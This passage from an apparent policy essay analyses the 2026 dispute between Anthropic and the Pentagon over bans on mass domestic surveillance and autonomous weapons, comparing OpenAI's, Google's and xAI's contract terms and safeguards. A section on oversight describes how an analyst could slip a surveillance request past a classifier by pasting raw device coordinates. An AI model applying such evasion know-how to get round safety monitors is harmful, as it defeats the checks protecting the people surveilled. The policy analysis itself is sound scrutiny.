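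Missile defence is harder to classify. Albergotti quotes Anthropic saying that "every iteration of our proposed contract language" would let its models support missile defence and similar uses. He also reports that Amodei told the Pentagon on 24 February that Claude could help automate missile defence. This is Anthropic's account, though Michael himself said the company had made exceptions of this kind.

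Yet Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets", and an interceptor with 90 seconds to pick out a warhead and hit it might well be one. Anthropic must have either allowed some autonomous weapons or counted a human who could halt the system as part of the loop. This partly supports the senior official who complained to Axios of a "considerable gray area" around both exceptions. Directive 3000.09 deals with this problem by exempting certain defensive systems, and a contract could have done the same.

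### The final drafts

Emails between Amodei and Michael document part of the negotiation, in which the two men traded contract language from 4 December to 4 March. On 15 February, Amodei wrote to clarify a few points because he thought the exchange of legal drafts might have obscured what Anthropic meant (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*).

More of the emails came out in court on 30 June. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, reports that Amodei refused to allow either use throughout, while the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses".

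Anthropic had reason to distrust any draft that kept the phrase "all lawful purposes," because the phrase could undo a limit stated elsewhere in the contract. Suppose one clause rules out mass domestic surveillance and the next allows the Department to use Claude for all lawful purposes. An agency then buys a city's location records and has Claude build a profile of each resident. The Department could argue that the purchase was lawful and that the first clause didn't count lawful analysis of purchased data as surveillance. A promise to follow the Department's current policy on autonomous weapons would be similarly weak, because the Department can change the policy. No wording could have given both sides everything they asked for, because Anthropic wanted the two uses ruled out even where the law allowed them and the Department wanted no restriction beyond the law.

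On 26 February, Amodei turned down what the Department called its "best and final offer", Duffy recounts in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. But Michael and Amodei kept negotiating. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here". Michael also thanked him for a quick draft and appears to have attached new contract language.

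Both sides seem to have believed this at the time. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei thought they had been "within inches of a deal". On 5 March, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the conversations had been productive and had covered ways to serve the Department while keeping to the two exceptions.

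But a source also told Axios that Hegseth still insisted on "all lawful uses". Michael may have been willing to accept wording that Hegseth would have rejected, or each side may have expected the other to give way. Michael's email shows that he thought an agreement was near, but it doesn't show which side had changed its position.

### The objection that a company should have no veto

On 27 February, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In a private meeting with Amodei on 24 February, he had called the company's concerns "understandable" and said that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised them, according to Anthropic's head of policy. The government did not dispute this account.

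Amodei accepts that a company should not have a say in military operations. On 5 March he repeated the company's statement of 27 February that operational decisions are the military's job, and wrote that the two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". A contract that forbids Claude to control a lethal drone applies to every mission, and the Department knows about the ban before it signs, so it can plan around it or buy from someone else. If Anthropic had to approve each strike, its executives would be taking part in command.

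Amodei's distinction fails if Anthropic's leaders asked Michael to telephone them for exceptions, because whoever answered the call would be making a decision in the middle of an attack. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later told the court that he was referring to this alleged request, which he dated to a meeting on 4 December. Anthropic denies making it, and Lin found no evidence in the record that the company had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself.

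Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic could enforce its limits. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that the company had put them in its contracts and built them into Claude. Lin found that for the Department's work they were "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. A monitor in the government's version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Claude's training might still lead it to refuse a request, but Anthropic could not order it to refuse one during an operation. The D.C. Circuit majority nonetheless accepted in September that the restrictions endangered national security.

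Duffy, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a better version of the objection because hers does not favour the Department. She wrote that a company's terms of service "cannot and should not map the legal boundaries" for AI in war or surveillance, and that this is a job for Congress. Her complaint that "some men in a room" were setting the terms with no democratic input applies to Hegseth's standard as much as to Amodei's exceptions.

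Anthropic can agree with nearly all of Duffy's argument. Amodei wrote that the Department has every right to choose other contractors, and he offered several times to help it move its work to one. He did not claim that his two exceptions should bind the government or other companies. Duffy shows why the exceptions would be a poor substitute for a law, but not that Anthropic should have dropped them while Congress was doing nothing.

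### The objection that two exceptions are too few

People who distrust military AI have the opposite complaint, that Anthropic's exceptions cover almost nothing that happens in war. For example, Claude reportedly played some part in the raid that captured Maduro. Neither exception applied, because soldiers decided whom to shoot and the target was a foreigner.

Anthropic does not seem to think it should have. The senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked about the raid in a way that implied disapproval, "because obviously there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot". Lin discusses what appears to be the same incident without naming the operation. The record before her did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance, law or morals, or something else. Neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Department, before it punished the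 company, that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Michael, in his own memorandum, described the use as "clearly permitted" by the existing terms. So if this was the Maduro raid, both sides agree the use was within the limits.

The surveillance exception also protects only Americans. If a government harms the residents of Chicago by profiling all of them with purchased data, it is hard to see why doing the same to the residents of Caracas would not harm them too. One reply is that a government can use files on its own voters to stay in power, which is the danger to democracy that Amodei stresses. This explains why he treats domestic surveillance as worse, but it doesn't make foreign surveillance harmless.

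The hardest case is the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, during the war that began on 28 February. Amnesty International described it as an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people, 120 of them children, and Human Rights Watch called for a war-crimes investigation. Bloomberg asked Amodei about it in June, in an interview about Claude's reported role in military targeting systems. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such use would not have violated the company's red lines.

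He was applying his own rule correctly. A model can propose a target, and as long as a person approves it, the weapon is not fully autonomous. But his reason for the rule also applies to uses the rule allows. If models make too many mistakes to choose targets alone, they will also make mistakes when they recommend targets to an officer, so safety depends on how carefully the officer checks. An officer with an hour and a recent photograph might notice a playground, while one with two hundred recommendations to get through before dawn might approve them all. Anthropic's exception treats both officers alike. The Minab strike raises the question of whether Anthropic drew its line in the right place, but there is no public proof that Claude contributed to the strike.

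A developer that doesn't know whether the military used its model in a particular strike would also have trouble finding out whether the military had broken one of the developer's two limits.

Anthropic has a practical reason not to go much further. If it banned the use of Claude in unlawful attacks, somebody at the company would have to judge individual attacks without seeing the prompts or the intelligence, which would give the company a role in operations. A ban on whole categories avoids this problem, and Anthropic could have added one, such as any use of Claude to pick human targets. It chose not to because it wants to help the military fight. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) groups Anthropic with OpenAI, Google and xAI as companies whose contract records show an "intimate relationship" with the military. Some of Anthropic's engineers appear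 to be uneasy about working with the Pentagon at all, according to a source who spoke to Axios in February, before the company had publicly refused anything.

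## The case for accepting the standard with safeguards

### Limits in the software

OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had rejected, and said it had kept the same limits anyway. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and updated on 2 March, lists three red lines. The Department may not use OpenAI's models for mass surveillance of Americans, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes decisions automatically, as in a "social credit" system, in which a government scores its citizens. The rule on automated decisions goes beyond what Anthropic had insisted on.

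OpenAI relies mostly on technical control to enforce these limits. It runs the models only on cloud servers, not on edge devices, which are computers at the place of use, such as inside a drone. It controls the "safety stack", its term for the protections around a model, including classifiers. Its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers also work with the government's users.

The company said that the military needs strong models because potential adversaries are adopting them, and that it had stayed out of classified work until its own safeguards were ready. It also wanted to calm the dispute and asked the Department to offer every developer the same terms.

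The argument for technical controls is that usage policies and contracts work only if the customer obeys them or somebody notices a breach. Suppose an officer asks a model to list the most active protesters in Denver. If the only safeguard is a contract term, the model may well write the list, and the developer may never hear about it. A classifier can block the answer before the officer sees it. OpenAI wrote that other developers had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. It claimed that its own agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

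Tillipman (2026), a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, argues that OpenAI's control of the cloud and the safety systems may restrict the Department more in practice than the written terms Anthropic wanted. Judge Lin's finding in August that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits gave this argument some support.

But that depends on whether OpenAI may block a lawful request that crosses a red line. If it may not, the safety stack only helps to enforce the law. If it may, the Department has accepted through OpenAI's software a limit on lawful use that it refused to accept in Anthropic's contract. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack but has not published the clause granting that discretion. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by anonymous writers who consulted an expert in national security law, questions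 how any of OpenAI's methods would work unless the company can block some lawful uses.

Amodei was harsher, calling the deal "80% safety theater" in a memo to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He also called OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's public statements "straight up lies", and apologised after the memo leaked (Fortune, 2026). Amodei had just lost the business to OpenAI. He was also probably judging from the drafts the Department had sent him, because the two companies never compared their terms, according to thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*.

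In September, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) provided some evidence of what the Department wants. It reported that a version of OpenAI's contract calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded form of that version. OpenAI says the phrase comes from an early draft by the Department and that OpenAI rejected it. Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, had asked for final contracts only. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but hours later, after The Intercept had approached OpenAI, said to disregard that confirmation.

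Even on OpenAI's account, the Department asked for a model that seldom refuses. What OpenAI signed is less clear. The clause wouldn't necessarily defeat the safety stack, because OpenAI could train a model to refuse very little and still use a separate classifier to block requests for surveillance.

NSPM-11 may be a bigger problem for OpenAI, which said in February that it would be "running and updating classifiers" itself. If the Department holds this contract to the memorandum's ban on unapproved changes, OpenAI may need permission to tighten its own safeguards.

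### The February text

OpenAI published two paragraphs of the contract in February. Their first sentence allows every lawful use that fits "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The Department decides what its operations require. The protocols might include OpenAI's safety stack, but the sentence does not mention it.

Under OpenAI's weapons clause, the system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but the ban applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore forbids nothing unless another rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 is the obvious candidate, but it requires only "appropriate" human judgment, and *All Lawful Use* points out that the government calls this a flexible term that can mean different things for different weapons. If the Department approves a drone that picks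 its own targets under the directive, OpenAI's clause arguably doesn't apply to it.

OpenAI's rule on high-stakes decisions has the same condition. It covers decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same laws and policies. If the Department had a model reject job applicants as security risks, and no regulation required a person to approve the rejections, OpenAI's rule would not require human approval either.

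Another sentence requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to go through rigorous testing under Directive 3000.09. This is a useful protection against weapons that don't work, but a fully autonomous weapon can still pass every test.

The paragraph on intelligence says that any handling of "private information" will comply with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, the Department's directives and Executive Order 12333, a 1981 order that governs much of what the intelligence agencies collect. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, objected that these rules have rarely prevented large-scale surveillance. He works on surveillance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, but wrote in a personal capacity. For a decade the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk under the foreign surveillance law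 that the contract cites, and military and intelligence agencies buy data from commercial brokers under the executive order.

The contract then forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Hardly any agency monitors people with no constraints. An agency that writes down a purpose, limits who may search the files and deletes them after five years can call its monitoring constrained, even if the files cover everyone in Ohio. EFF, a digital-rights group, asked who decides what "unconstrained" means and said lawyers sometimes call such phrases "weasel words".

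The same sentence ends "as consistent with these authorities". This could mean that the ban covers only monitoring that the listed laws already forbid, and so adds nothing to them. The last sentence bars domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which generally keeps the army out of policing, and other laws allow it, so it also bars only what the law already forbids.

OpenAI answered that the Department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, and that the contract explicitly excludes it from lawful use. The sentence on unconstrained monitoring is the closest the February text comes to such an exclusion.

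OpenAI's national security chief, Katrina Mulligan, seems to have misunderstood the law on this point. Asked on X whether the Pentagon could get or analyse commercially available data on a large scale, she replied that it "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) contrasts her answer with a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes the government, including the Pentagon, collecting such data. If OpenAI's negotiators shared her belief, they may have thought that "all lawful purposes" excluded a practice the Pentagon considers lawful.

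### What OpenAI added in March

After heavy public criticism, Altman went back to the Department within days and admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as Axios reported. The two sides agreed to add two sentences to it. One, which begins "Consistent with applicable laws", bars the Department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the other, the Department states that it understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

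The March text clearly improves on the February text, which covered only "private information" and so did not prevent the use of personal data from brokers, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted. The March text names such data and applies to domestic surveillance of any scale, so on its face it protects one person as well as a whole city.

The word "intentionally" weakens this protection. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the language on intent was a "get out of jail free card". Agencies that collect data on foreigners often collect data on Americans too, which the government calls incidental collection. Laperruque cites the US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% were Americans, the command acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track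 any of them.

The meaning of "surveillance" is also disputed. According to Laperruque, the government has long maintained that the word refers to collecting data, not to searching data it already has. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would apply the word to dossiers that a model builds from federal and commercial databases. Carson isn't neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. The March text also counts against his reading, because it mentions the "use" of purchased data, and that mention would be pointless if only collection counted. A court might well side with OpenAI, but the Department will interpret the words first, probably in secret.

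OpenAI also said the Department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. None of the published clauses contains this promise. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that a genuine exclusion would be in the contract, not in a tweet. Carson did not believe the contract contained the exclusion.

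Laperruque thought the exclusion was meaningful because these agencies buy so much data, but he asked what would happen in a joint task force that includes their staff, or if an agency asked another office to run a search for it. The exclusion may also be temporary, since Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

### One analyst, two versions of the contract

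Suppose an analyst at a military command, outside the intelligence agencies, is preparing for troops to arrive in an American city. Her command has bought a year of phone-location records from a broker. She asks the model to find every phone that was at a protest group's office for an evening, work out where each owner sleeps, and rank the owners by how likely they are to confront the troops.

Under the February text, the Department has a decent argument that she may do this. It can say that the purchase needed no warrant and that records on open sale are not private information. It can also say that she needs no foreign intelligence purpose because she is protecting troops, not gathering intelligence, and that a search for one group's visitors before one deployment counts as constrained. OpenAI could dispute every step, but because the contract grants all lawful uses, it would be arguing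 about what the law allows.

The March text makes her request much harder to defend, because she is using commercially acquired information and deliberately looking for Americans. The Department would have to argue that searching records it already owns is not surveillance, or that one search is not tracking. The word "use" counts against the first argument, and following people home over a year looks a lot like tracking.

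Suppose she instead asks for every phone that came near a visiting foreign arms dealer. The model returns profiles of 3,000 people, most of them Americans who used the same gym or train. The Department can say it was deliberately tracking one foreigner and picked up the Americans by accident. The March text probably allows this, and her command now has 3,000 profiles it can search again. The amendment would stop an analyst who openly targets Americans, but it would do much less to stop one who has, or can claim to have, a foreign target.

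### Whether the rules stay as they were at signing

The Department can change its own policies, but OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". If so, later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text supports this only in the sentence on testing, which cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023. The ban on directing autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date, and the opening sentence refers to "applicable law", which would ordinarily mean the law in force when the Department uses the model.

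OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said the company intended "all lawful use" to mean lawful when the contract was signed. *All Lawful Use* calls this a "highly non-standard interpretation", and the expert its writers consulted agreed. An unpublished clause could still establish that meaning for the whole contract. Without one, OpenAI would have to persuade a court that the Department had understood the words in the same unusual way.

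This became a practical question in June, when the White House ordered a revision of the directive. Yet even if OpenAI is right about the date, it gains little on weapons, because the 2023 directive already allows the Department to field autonomous weapons. It would gain more on surveillance, because a president can rewrite Executive Order 12333 without Congress.

### Whether autonomous weapons need a model on board

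Before the deal, Altman told staff in a memo that he wanted a contract for any use except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. His examples were domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. He seems to have expected the law to rule out the surveillance and cloud-only deployment to rule out the weapons. OpenAI's page likewise says that powering fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment".

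This is true of some weapons. If an enemy jams a small drone's radio link, the drone needs software on board to keep attacking, and an interceptor in its last seconds of flight can't wait for a distant server. But as *All Lawful Use* points out, a model in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot can.

A model could also choose targets without steering anything. Running on a server, it could watch video from twenty drones, pick out a truck and send the coordinates to a missile that flies there by itself, all without a human choosing the target. Keeping the model off the weapon would not prevent this, so OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers, its staff and the conditional clause.

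Altman's public wording does not settle whether a human must oversee a weapon before it fires. When he announced OpenAI's Pentagon deal, he described the company's principle as "human responsibility for the use of force". The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* contrasts this with Anthropic's demand for human oversight, and notes that people can assign responsibility after a weapon has fired.

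### Whether OpenAI could detect a breach and leave

OpenAI says its setup lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. To do this, it has to see at least some of what users type on networks where the prompts are secret. Its employees with security clearances could read them if the Department allows it. Biddle's report on the companies' contracts describes a contract document dated 27 February that provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at the combatant commands that run operations. The government blacked out the document's entire "System Oversight" section. So OpenAI and the Department apparently agreed on some kind of oversight, but there's no public evidence of what OpenAI can see or stop.

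Reading the prompts might not be enough anyway. A good classifier would probably catch an analyst who asks about visitors to a protest group. But she could instead paste in a table of device numbers and coordinates and ask the model to group them by overnight location. Neither a classifier nor an engineer could easily tell whose phones they were or why she wanted them grouped.

The Intercept pointed out that the Department also employs more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians, and OpenAI's engineers can watch only a small part of what they do. *All Lawful Use* strongly doubts that the Department would keep the engineers meaningfully informed about sensitive work.

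OpenAI says that if it did find a breach, it could end the contract, "as with any contract". But under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier generally has to keep working while it disputes a breach with the government. OpenAI's award is an "other transaction agreement", according to Poulson, a journalist who tracks military technology contracts. Such agreements fall outside the standard procurement rules, so OpenAI may have negotiated a broader right to leave. It would still have to show that the Department broke the terms, and the two could argue for months over whether an analyst acted "intentionally". OpenAI may also hesitate to leave after seeing what the Department did to Anthropic.

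thezvi, in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, concluded that the terms ultimately don't matter, because the two sides are simply trusting each other. OpenAI trusts the Department not to go too far, and the Department trusts OpenAI not to let its safety mechanisms get in the way of operations. There is something to this, especially since Altman told employees that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the technology, according to a CNBC report that The Intercept cites. But it goes too far. Most officials try to follow the rules they are given, and after March an honest lawyer at the Department would have had a reason to turn the analyst down.

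Rozenshtein said OpenAI could clear up the doubts only by releasing the contract. He thought OpenAI might know its red lines were "fake" and want good publicity, or might understand the contract differently than the Department did. Mulligan had promised to explain the terms more fully, but then told a critic that she did not think she was obliged to share the contract's language.

OpenAI does not seem to have published another amendment since March. In September its spokesman, Nate Evans, told Biddle that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines, and listed "to direct autonomous weapons systems" as a forbidden use, without conditions. Either the signed contract is stricter than the clause OpenAI published, or Evans left out the part about what law and policy require.

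### Google's agreement

Google's AI principles used to rule out surveillance and technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people. Biddle recounts that Google dropped this ban in 2025, before this dispute began, so the ban was no longer in place when the Department asked for any lawful use.

In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Department use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The technology news site The Information reported the deal, and a source confirmed the "all lawful use" standard to Axios, in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google's public sector unit called the agreement an amendment to its existing contract. But Reuters said in a story in The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify the report, and nobody has published the text, so the account of the wording below relies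 largely on The Information.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* quotes the main clause, under which the Pentagon "should not" use the system for mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Lawyers usually write "shall not" to create an obligation, and "should not" sounds more like advice. The oversight condition may also apply to surveillance, which would let the Pentagon carry out mass surveillance as long as a person supervised it.

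Google's clause is wider than OpenAI's in one respect. It mentions "target selection", so it would clearly cover a model that only picks out a truck in drone video for a missile to hit.

Google reportedly has much less control over enforcement. It must adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, and the agreement gives it no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, posted that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". If the reported wording is accurate, he is largely right. Google could presumably still complain to the Department about a use, but no report describes a procedure for complaints or any duty for the Department to respond.

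A Google spokesperson defended the agreement to the Washington Examiner, saying that the company was proud to be part of a broad group of suppliers and that it supports areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*). These uses are mostly uncontroversial. But a contract for any lawful purpose covers far more, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East lists mission planning and weapons targeting among the classified uses.

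Google can still choose which projects to join. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. But under the reported terms, it can't stop the Pentagon from using Gemini to plan a lawful drone attack.

### The terms side by side

Biddle found no section on oversight in the contract papers released for Google and xAI. That proves little, because as of September the government had not released the companies' agreements for classified networks. Poulson notes that the government also doesn't have to disclose other transaction agreements on its public spending website. The table shows which terms are public and where they come from.

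| Company | Permitted uses | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Technical safeguards | Right to object or leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes (published excerpt) | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data (published excerpt). No use by the NSA without a new agreement (company statement, clause unpublished) | No independent direction where law or policy requires human control (published excerpt) | Cloud only, with a safety stack that OpenAI controls (company statement, clause unpublished) | OpenAI says it could terminate after a breach (clause unpublished) |
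| Google | Any lawful government purpose (press reports, contract unpublished) | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight (press reports) | Same wording, including target selection (press reports) | Google adjusts settings and filters at the government's request (press reports) | No veto over lawful operational decisions (press reports). Any right to terminate is unpublished |
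| xAI, now part of SpaceX | All lawful use (defence official) | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection | "Lawful operational use" (Department's release) | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Anthropic (final position, no agreement) | Most uses, with two exceptions (court findings) | No mass domestic surveillance | No fully autonomous weapons | In the version already supplied, no power to block prompts or see risk scores (court findings) | Anthropic disclaimed any veto over operations (company statement) |

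## The case for a common line among the companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all included terms on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons in their contracts or drafts, but each bargained alone and got a different result. In February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI argued that their employers should jointly hold to the same limits.

### The employees' letter

The employees made this argument in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which they began signing just before Hegseth's deadline. They wanted the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to keep refusing to let the Department use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

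The signers objected to how they thought the Department was negotiating. "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in," they wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. They added that this could work only while the companies didn't know each other's positions. A Google executive who expects OpenAI to sign may see little point in refusing, because Google would lose the contract and the Department would get the technology anyway. She would have less to fear from refusing if she knew that OpenAI would refuse too.

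Some of what officials did fits this description. They negotiated with several developers at once, and one official told the press that a rival of Anthropic had accepted the terms, without naming it. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised his concerns. But a buyer with four possible suppliers would normally talk to all of them, and mentioning a competitor's offer is ordinary bargaining. No public document seems to show that officials set out to divide the companies.

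The signers also addressed Google and OpenAI but left out xAI, which had accepted the Department's standard by 23 February. Even if Google and OpenAI had done everything the signers wanted, the Department would still have had one frontier developer willing to sell for any lawful use.

The organisers did not work at Google or OpenAI, and said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, they verified that every signer was a current employee, and about half the signers kept their names private. Press accounts don't explain how the organisers checked.

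By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the open letter. The latest count by company is 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI on 28 February, according to mr-branding's blog post *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The latest exact total seems to be 957 on 4 March, according to 김's report in the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, *“우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발* (2026), which does not separate the two companies.

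On the February count, the signers made up about 0.3% of the nearly 200,000 employees at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and roughly 1% of the fewer than 10,000 at OpenAI. Many Alphabet employees don't work on AI models, so the share among those who build them was presumably higher. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for the same limits on Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*.

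In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which Google helped the military analyse drone footage, and persuaded the company not to renew the contract. Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Pressure on Google alone had only changed who did the work, which is a decent argument for putting pressure on two companies at once.

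This time both companies signed, OpenAI within two days of the letter's first press coverage and Google in late April. Turner, the DeepMind researcher who criticised Google's contract, has since left the company. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior management had insisted Google wouldn't cave, and that a framework he proposed was not evaluated. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned over her company's deal. More resignations followed at Google DeepMind in the autumn, according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

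### Who supported Anthropic, and what they defended

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued the government, 37 employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. Dean, Google's chief scientist, was among them. They signed in a personal capacity, so even his signature did not commit Google to anything.

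In that brief, the employees warned that punishing a leading American developer would hurt the country's competitiveness in AI. In April, employees of the two companies filed another brief, this time in the D.C. Circuit, defending the limits themselves. They argued that Anthropic's technical concerns were legitimate and that the risks of the two uses were "profound", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google employees support Anthropic's AI 'red lines'* (2026).

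The trade associations defended much less. On 4 March, four of them wrote to Trump asking him to reconsider the designation, according to TechNet's *Advancing American AI Innovation* (2026). They said they were worried about the precedent "rather than the treatment of any one company", and they did not ask the government to accept a limit on surveillance or weapons. Reuters' *Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned'* (2026) reports that the Information Technology Industry Council wrote to Hegseth the same day to object to the use of such a designation in a procurement dispute, without naming Anthropic. The Council's members include Nvidia and Amazon, and also OpenAI, according to Outlook Business' *US Tech Industry Pushes Back on Pentagon Move Targeting Anthropic*. All three companies later appeared on the Department's list of suppliers for classified work.

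The associations went a little further in a June brief to Judge Lin (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). They pointed out that Congress has told agencies for over thirty years to buy commercially available technology where they can. The associations' members therefore sell to the government on commercial terms, "much as Anthropic has". They argued that if a disagreement over such terms can get a company blacklisted, some companies will decide that government work isn't worth the risk. They also said the Department may have violated the First Amendment by trying to make Anthropic alter an "expressive product".

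This is a defence of a company's right to propose terms without being punished beyond losing the sale. A company can believe in that right and still accept any lawful use of its own products, as several of the associations' members may have done.

Two of Anthropic's competitors took their own positions. OpenAI said that the government should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that it had told the government so. Microsoft asked the court for a pause so that the two sides could negotiate, and stated limits that sound like Anthropic's. It opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance and did not want machines to be able to "independently start a war". The second limit is much narrower than Anthropic's, because it doesn't cover a drone that picks its own targets in a war already under way.

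Microsoft also wrote that Anthropic and the government had "substantial common ground", which it believed the rest of the industry shared. The industry largely disliked the designation but was less united on the limits, and the heads of the two companies that most needed to cooperate were attacking each other. Amodei accused OpenAI of safety theater. Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, which Nolan read as a swipe at Anthropic.

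### What a common line could consist of

The companies could make matching commitments independently. OpenAI says its red lines are "generally shared by several other frontier labs", so to some extent this has already happened. But each company defines its own commitments and can withdraw them. Google dropped its pledge against weapons and surveillance in 2025, and OpenAI's published ban on directing autonomous weapons applies only where some other rule requires human control.

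A joint refusal would bind the companies more tightly. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would promise one another not to sell to the Department unless it accepted the two limits. Each could then refuse with some confidence that the others wouldn't take the contract. The employees' call to "stand together" comes close to such a pledge, though they did not propose a formal agreement.

The companies could also draft standard contract terms. One clause might bar the customer from using a model to build profiles of Americans from purchased data, even if the purchase was lawful. If all the companies used the clause, the Department could no longer find a supplier willing to weaken "shall not" to "should not". The companies would be more tightly bound if they promised to insist on the clause than if they only recommended it.

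OpenAI tried to get common terms through the customer instead. When it announced its agreement in February, it said it had asked the Department to offer the same terms to all AI companies and to try to resolve its differences with Anthropic. This was an unusual request from a supplier, because OpenAI had just become one of very few developers with a classified contract and was inviting competitors to join it.

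The Department doesn't seem to have publicly answered OpenAI's request to offer other companies the same terms. Under the terms Google reportedly got two months later, it must adjust its filters when the government asks, while OpenAI says it has full control over its own safeguards. Either the Department didn't offer Google the same deal or Google didn't take it. OpenAI's terms would also have required Anthropic to accept "all lawful purposes", the phrase it had rejected. If the Department had granted OpenAI's request, the companies could have ended up with a common line weaker than the one Anthropic was defending.

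In its update of 2 March, OpenAI said that the Department also planned to convene a working group of leaders from the frontier developers, cloud providers, and the Department's policy and operational staff. OpenAI expected the group to be an important forum on new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. There appears to be no public record that it had met by early December, and it is unclear whether the Department would have invited a company it had just called a security risk.

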